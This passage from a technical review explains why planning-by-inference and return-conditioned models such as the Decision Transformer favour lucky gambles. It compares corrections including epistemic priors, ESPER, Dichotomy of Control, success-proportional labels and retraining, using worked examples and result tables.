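One proposed replacement is the divergence between predicted and desired futures, over both hidden states and observations. It still rewards information, and its starting point is easier to justify. It differs from expected free energy only by the ambiguity term, so it gives the safe payment and the gamble the same scores as expected free energy does.

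Friston and colleagues defend expected free energy in another way. They put −G into the logarithm of the prior over policies, so the agent expects in advance to follow policies with low expected free energy and can then select a policy by ordinary inference. This makes the mathematics consistent, but the prior still needs a justification. They try to justify it with an argument from the statistical physics of systems that persist over time.

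The dispute continues. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) compare four formulas that researchers use for the score. They can derive all four from risk over observations plus ambiguity, the starting point used above, if the preferences link states to observations in the same way as the model. However, they know of no rigorous justification for starting there. Starting from risk over hidden states has a justification but yields only two of the four. They also show that when observations reveal the state imperfectly, the shared link rules out some preferences over observations.

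### Adding epistemic priors

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes "optimistic inference" as a known challenge for planning by inference and credits Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues with a correction. The paper itself aims to obtain expected free energy by minimising a single variational free energy, with no special procedure for planning.

To do this, the paper multiplies the model by the preference distribution and three "epistemic priors". One favours plans that could lead to many different states. Another favours states with predictable observations. The third favours observations that would teach the agent about an unknown fact θ. The main proposition is that minimising the free energy of this enlarged model means minimising

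E[G(plan)] + complexity,

up to a constant, where complexity is the divergence of the agent's beliefs from the original model. G here also includes a reward for learning about θ, called novelty.

The proposition shows that expected free energy can arise from variational inference, but not that it must. The paper acknowledges that its priors were constructed to produce this result. The priors also depend on the beliefs the program computes, so both must be solved for together.

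The experiments test whether these priors make an agent look for information. In a T-shaped maze, one arm has a reward, and a cue elsewhere shows which arm it is. Over 200 runs, the agent with epistemic priors always visited the cue and found the reward. Two other agents never visited the cue. One used plain marginal inference and found the reward 48 per cent of the time, and the other used the correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues and found it 52 per cent of the time.

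A second maze adapts the reactivity test described earlier, with a cue that shows which of two locations is the goal. The agent with epistemic priors earned the full reward of 1 every time. Marginal inference always took a safe reward of 0.33, and the corrected version averaged 0.18. A standard expected-free-energy planner, which scores fixed sequences of actions, averaged 0.56 because it often failed to account for being able to react to the cue.

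The paper concludes that epistemic priors are necessary for reliable information-seeking, but this holds only for the kinds of planner it compares. The policies in its variational planners depend on the agent's location but not on what the cue has shown. As with the learning agents discussed earlier, a planner that treated its beliefs as part of the state would need no information bonus. In the T-maze, for example, reading the cue first is worth 1 and guessing is worth 0 on average. The bonus is a substitute for that kind of planning and takes less computation.

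In the third test, an agent with a narrow field of view had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Marginal inference succeeded in 4 per cent of 100 runs, while the epistemic priors and the planning correction each reached 89 per cent. The paper takes this as confirmation that the planning correction is necessary, but the objective with epistemic priors did equally well without it.

### A forecast that inference can change

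In both mazes, as in the original reactivity test, an agent that plans well is certain to get the full reward, so the results cannot show whether the method avoids tempting gambles. The mathematics suggests that it does not avoid such gambles when there is only a single decision.

The scores of 4.02 and 4.20 assumed that the agent's forecast was the model's true distribution, P(x|a). The new free energy also lets the forecast change, with complexity as the price. For a visible outcome, the best forecast is proportional to the square root of P(x|a) · exp(αU(x)), and action a ends up with a weight of

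p(a) · ( Σₓ √(P(x|a) · exp(αU(x))) )².

This weight is never less than the weight under the three-line query, because the square of a sum of positive numbers is at least the sum of their squares. At α = 1 the safe payment's weight is still 2.72, but the gamble's rises from 15.74 to 23.05. The agent now gambles 89 per cent of the time and believes that a gamble wins with probability 0.80. If the program instead updates the forecast with the epistemic priors held fixed and then recomputes the priors, the agent gambles 88 per cent of the time.

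Wishful thinking returns because the agent can again accept a penalty for forecasting lucky outcomes. The logarithm in the expected log preference protects against this only if the forecast matches the model. Levine's restriction on the dynamics would ensure that match here too.

### Corrections for planning and for information

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues rewrite the epistemic priors as entropy terms, which makes their effects easier to see. Their first theorem states that the free energy with epistemic priors equals the free energy without them plus

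Σ ( 2H(o|s′,θ) − H(s′|s,a) − H(o|s′) ),

summed over the steps of the plan. The agent minimises the total, so a positive term is a cost and a negative term is a reward. One copy of H(o|s′,θ) penalises ambiguity. The other combines with −H(o|s′) to reward novelty. The term −H(s′|s,a) rewards unpredictable transitions, and is the source of the entropy bonus in the gamble.

They argue that these terms add expected free energy to marginal inference but do not turn it into planning. To get planning, they add the correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which penalises the policy entropy, Σ H(a|s). They prove in a second theorem that optimising the combined objective gives the policy with the highest log total weight under the enlarged model.

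The agent finds this policy with an extended form of value belief propagation. Because the objective penalizes some entropy terms and rewards others, the usual convergence guarantees don't apply, and Nuijten and colleagues have to tune how much weight each update gives to the old estimate relative to the new one for each problem.

The tests of the corrections used three grid worlds, with 1,000 runs of each method. In Frozen Lake, a scan makes all later readings of the ice more precise. In RockSample, the agent can check whether a rock is valuable before collecting it, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, the agent searches for gold among hidden dangers, and a scan makes its readings more precise for only one step.

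| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and transition terms | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All terms | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In RockSample, only the method that rewarded novelty did not go straight to the exit. In Frozen Lake, a penalty on ambiguity was enough, because scanning permanently improved the agent's view. As with the T-maze, the planners held their beliefs about θ fixed while planning, so they could not anticipate learning from a reading. The results show that an information bonus helps such planners greatly.

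The experiments provide less evidence about the planning correction. The only method without it also lacked every epistemic term, so no experiment tested the epistemic terms without the correction. None of the three worlds isolates a choice between a safe reward and a gamble with known odds, either.

Nuijten and colleagues describe the planning correction as penalising plans that rely on lucky outcomes. In the single decision, however, it only makes the agent stop sampling and always take the action with the best score. Whether that helps depends on the forecast, as the probability of gambling at α = 1 shows:

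| Objective | Forecast fixed to the model | Forecast free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 0.456 | 0.895 |
| Expected free energy with the planning correction | 0 | 1 |

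## Sequence models conditioned on a high return

In offline reinforcement learning, a planner can learn from a fixed set of recorded runs without modelling the environment or acting in it. One popular approach trains a model to predict each recorded action from the state and the return that the run went on to collect. To choose an action, we give the model the current state and a high target return, and it produces the kind of action that came before such returns in the records. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and also takes earlier states, actions and rewards as input. *RvS* (2021) puts such methods in one framework with models that condition on reaching a goal.

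Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to work out what a flexible model learns from unlimited data:

π(a|s) = β(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s).

Here g is the target return, and β is the behaviour policy, which is whatever chose the actions in the records. β serves as the action prior. P(g|s,a) is the probability that a recorded run reached g after action a in state s, whether through luck or good choices. The formula is the three-line query with the exponential replaced by a strict condition on the return.

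### A losing bet in the records

Suppose the records contain 1,000 runs of a single choice, whether to take a bet. Declining always returns 1. Taking the bet returns 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise.

| Recorded action | Runs returning 5 | Runs returning 1 | Runs returning −1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0 | 900 | 0 | 1 |
| Bet | 10 | 0 | 90 | −0.4 |

The best recorded return is 5, and all ten runs that reached it took the bet. Given a target of 5, the model therefore always bets and averages −0.4. Copying the recorded actions would average 0.86. A million runs in the same proportions would produce the same policy, so more data doesn't help.

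A target of 1 would make the model decline every time. But the user would have to know that 1 is the right target, and in some problems no target works.

### Three games of chance

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, were the first to demonstrate the problem thoroughly. They note that researchers had mostly tested such models on simulated robots and Atari games, where chance plays little or no part. They built three tasks where chance matters.

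"You Can't Count on Luck" describes a gambling task whose training data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third never returns 1. With 100 runs of each, conditioning on a return of 1 selects 100 safe runs and 50 lucky gambles, so the model gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

The second task is Connect Four against an opponent that refuses to play in the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time. Some of the recorded games come from a player that always uses that column and can win when the opponent fails to block it. The third task is a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, with a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile.

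The table gives each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) is a standard offline method that estimates the value of each action. ESPER is Paster and colleagues' proposed correction.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (0.2 in the text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

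The paper's figures for Connect Four are inconsistent. The table of scores lists 0.8 for the Decision Transformer, but according to the text, it cannot average more than 0.2, or about 60 per cent wins. If 0.8 is right, return conditioning beat CQL on that task. The other two results don't depend on which figure is right. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5 per cent of the records to all five million steps improved ESPER's performance but did not change the return-conditioned model's.

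### When a target return is safe to use

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning works under fairly strict conditions. Suppose a run has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and each step departs from a deterministic outcome with probability at most ε. Suppose also that from every starting state, at least a fraction c of recorded runs reach the target, and that the user lowers the target by each reward as it arrives. Then the policy's average return falls short of the average target by at most

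ε · (1/c + 2) · H².

The policy is optimal if the environment is fully deterministic, the target is the best achievable return, and some recorded runs reach that target.

A small ε is not enough if the target can be reached only by luck, because c is then small too. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action returns 1 − ε, and a gamble returns 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. If ε = 0.01 and both actions appear equally often in the records, a model conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles. Its average return is 0.01, while the safe action would have returned 0.99.

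In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, two actions each return either 1 or 0. The good action returns 1 in 99 per cent of its runs but makes up only 1 per cent of the records. The bad action returns 1 in 1 per cent of its runs and makes up the rest. In 10,000 runs, each action therefore has 99 successes, so a model given a target of 1 chooses between them with equal probability. Brandfonbrener and colleagues present this as a bias of return conditioning in random environments, but it is prior bias rather than wishful thinking, because the utility is always 1 or 0. Randomness matters only because it lets the bad action succeed sometimes. If the bad action always returned 0, a target of 1 would rule it out however common it was.

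Even in deterministic environments, good runs may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case where the best plan repeats an action that the behaviour policy seldom takes. Conditioning on a useful target return then requires about 10^(H/2) recorded runs of H steps each, which is ten billion runs when H is 20. Dynamic programming needs only examples of each transition. If some runs go from A to B and others from B to a reward, it can join them into a rewarded path from A, which researchers call stitching. A return-conditioned model has no rewarded run that starts at A to learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists missing high-return runs and the inability to stitch as limits of the approach.

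One experiment tested the coverage problem with a point moving on a plane towards a rewarded region inside a ring of penalties. The training data came from a random walk, which usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal. The return-conditioned models never learned to earn a positive return, although the motion was deterministic. Methods based on dynamic programming also mostly did better than return-conditioned models on standard test data. An exception was a set of 25 human demonstrations of a pen-handling task, on which the Decision Transformer did better.

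### Keeping chance out of the condition

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach a target only if conditioning on the target leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. Conditioning on a high return usually changes them, because the runs that reach it contain more lucky transitions than average. Paster and colleagues therefore replace each run's own return with the average return of a group of similar runs.

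ESPER forms the groups with neural networks trained against each other. One network assigns each run to a group and is rewarded if the group helps predict the run's actions. A second network predicts the next state from the history and the group. The first network is penalized when the group makes that prediction easier, so it learns to leave out information about luck. ESPER then computes each group's average return and trains the policy with that average as the target.

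In the betting records, ideal groups would separate bets from refusals, but not winning bets from losing ones. All 100 bets, including the ten that won, would get the label −0.4, and all the refusals would get 1. Refusals would then have the highest label. A user can pick this label even if refusals are rare, so the grouping also reduces prior bias.

ESPER needs an accurate prediction of the next state to tell luck from choice. Paster and colleagues add that its training can be sensitive to settings, and that the same records can be grouped in many different ways. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER's test covers random states but not random rewards, so a group can still reveal a lucky reward. They also object that two groups with different behaviour can have the same average return, in which case one target return produces a mixture of both.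 If one group turns left at two junctions and the other turns right at both, a policy that sees only its present location may go left and then right.

Their own example has an action that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and another that always pays 10. A target of 100 selects the first, which averages 1. Their method, also called Dichotomy of Control, gives the policy a learned summary z of the run's future instead of a target return. Training requires that

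MI(r; z | history, s, a) = 0 and MI(s′; z | history, s, a) = 0

at every step, where MI is mutual information. Once we know the history, the state and the action, z must tell us nothing more about the reward or the next state. It may still describe which actions are coming. An ordinary limit on the total information in z would not do, because a tight limit removes information about actions and a loose one lets luck back in.

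A separate network learns V(z), the average return of runs with a given summary z. To act, the program draws many values of z, picks the one with the highest V(z) and follows the matching policy throughout the run. Yang and colleagues prove that V(z) equals that policy's actual average return, assuming that the records follow the true dynamics and that training leaves no errors. In practice, the program penalises mutual information but may not eliminate it, so z can still reflect some luck.

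Dichotomy of Control tested its method on the pair of actions that give a reward of 1 or 0, with 1,000 recorded choices. Return conditioning picked each action half the time at every setting. The Dichotomy of Control method came close to the best possible score, even when the better action made up only a tenth of the records. It can correct prior bias here because it picks the action with the highest average return, instead of weighting actions by how often they appear.

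In a slippery grid called FrozenLake, the advantage of Dichotomy of Control over the Decision Transformer depended on the recorded games. When the records came from a fairly good player, the two methods did about equally well. When 70 per cent of the recorded moves were random, the Decision Transformer did hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still found reasonable policies. Dichotomy of Control also did better on simulated robots with added noise, especially on harder ones such as a humanoid. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not solve stitching.

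### Labels in proportion to return

Daniel Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* gives a simpler way to remove the preference for luck. The method rescales every return to between 0 and 1, then labels each run a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. Training only on the successes then weights each action by its average rescaled return, just as using utility itself as the factor did for a single decision.

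In the betting records, returns of −1, 1 and 5 become 0, 1/3 and 1. About 300 of the 900 refusals and all ten winning bets count as successes. The new policy bets 3 per cent of the time, down from 10 per cent in the records, and the average return rises from 0.86 to 0.95.

Russo proves that conditioning on success can never lower the success rate, even in a random environment, but the improvement may be tiny. If two actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time and appear equally often in the records, one round of conditioning raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, which closes 1 per cent of the gap to the best policy. In each state, the relative gain from the new action probabilities equals their χ² divergence from the old ones, a measure of how much the policy changed. A user can therefore tell that conditioning has achieved little just by comparing the new policy with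 the old one.

The guarantee does not cover conditioning on a return threshold, which can favour reliable or volatile actions depending on the cut-off. In Russo's example, 99 volatile actions average 0.5 and one action reliably returns about 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 favours the reliable action, while a threshold of 0.99 favours the volatile ones.

Developers of language models also use success conditioning when they fine-tune a model on its own highly rated answers. Russo points out that the transitions are deterministic in this case, because the model adds each word or word fragment it chooses to the text. Luck can then affect the result only through the rating, for example if the grader is unreliable.

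### Incoherence and retraining

A conditioned model can also misjudge an action by assuming the wrong later actions. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) illustrates this with a mountain race. A runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, each of which then forks. On the ridge, one fork guarantees a win and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, each fork gives a 3/4 chance of winning.

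If the prior picks forks at random, the runner wins half the time on the ridge and three quarters of the time in the forest. Conditioning on a win therefore chooses the ridge with probability 0.4. Yet once on the ridge, the same conditioned model always takes the winning fork. The ridge is therefore worth 1 to a runner who uses this model, but the model makes its first choice as if the ridge were worth 0.5.

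Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence. For a policy π, let Q^π(s,a) be the logarithm of the probability that every remaining step is optimal if the agent takes action a and then follows π. They compare π with the policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q^π(s,a)/δ), where δ is a temperature. The incoherence of π is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' distributions over runs, which is zero when the policies agree. A coherent policy need not be the best one, since with δ = 1 the coherent policy in the race takes the ridge 57 per cent of the time.

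They propose removing incoherence by retraining. The model acts in the environment, trains on all its runs, successful or not, and conditions on success again. In the race, the probability of taking the ridge is 40 per cent after one round, 47 after two, 54 after three and over 95 after thirteen. Like the repeated conditioning described earlier, this weakens the original prior, but it also updates the assumption about later actions.

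Their theorem states that the average return never falls from one round to the next. If the prior gives every action a positive probability, the policy also converges to an optimal one. The theorem is stated for random environments too, but its proof is about the probability of success rather than the average return. The two are equivalent when success is a yes-or-no goal. For the two actions that return 1 or 0, a second round raises the good action's share from 50 to 99 per cent.

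They can disagree when success has probability exp(r), as in the paper's general framework. In the original choice between a safe payment of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 5, subtracting 5 from every payoff ensures that no reward is positive. Starting from equal priors, the model then gambles 85 per cent of the time after one round and 97 per cent after two. Its average return, in the original units, falls from 0.75 to 0.57 and then 0.51. Each round strengthens the risk bias, as repeated conditioning on exponentiated utility does. The claim about average return holds in deterministic environments, but this example contradicts it for random ones.

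Karwowski and Douglas also prove that in deterministic environments, k rounds of retraining give the same policy as multiplying α by k. In their counterexample for random environments, the results differ only slightly, 41.0 against 41.2 per cent. The gap is much wider in the safe-versus-gamble example, where the odds on the gamble are 34 to 1 after two rounds and 298 to 1 after doubling α.

They describe incoherence as a structural explanation for the failures that Paster and colleagues found. In the race, however, incoherence appears to be a different fault, because no lucky transition misleads the runner, and the first choice is too pessimistic about the ridge rather than too optimistic. Their experiments cover only toy problems, so nobody has yet measured how much incoherence harms a trained Decision Transformer.

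Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, studied a related form of retraining that teaches a model to follow commands to reach a given goal or return within a given number of steps. The Decision Transformer corresponds roughly to the first round of this retraining. They prove that the results stay near-optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic and either extra conditions hold or a small amount of random action is mixed in. But in some random environments, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can change performance abruptly. Their proofs assume finitely many states and unlimited data.

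### Matching the correction to the fault

| Method | Removes the preference for luck | Removes prior bias | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High target return | Only if the environment is deterministic | Only if the environment is deterministic | Recorded runs that reach the best achievable return |
| ESPER | Yes, if groups carry no information about luck | Largely, among recorded behaviours | Enough runs of each behaviour to average, and predictable state transitions |
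| Dichotomy of Control | Yes, including luck in rewards | Largely, among recorded behaviours | Enough runs of each behaviour to average, and records that follow the true dynamics |
| Labels in proportion to return | Yes | No, in a single round | Returns with known upper and lower limits |
| Retraining | No | Yes | New runs in the environment, and a positive probability for every action |

The last two methods can be combined, since one removes the preference for luck and the other gradually reduces the prior's influence. In the betting example, a second round of proportional labels on fresh runs would cut betting from 3 to about 1 per cent. But this requires the planner to act between rounds, which may be impossible if it has only the records.
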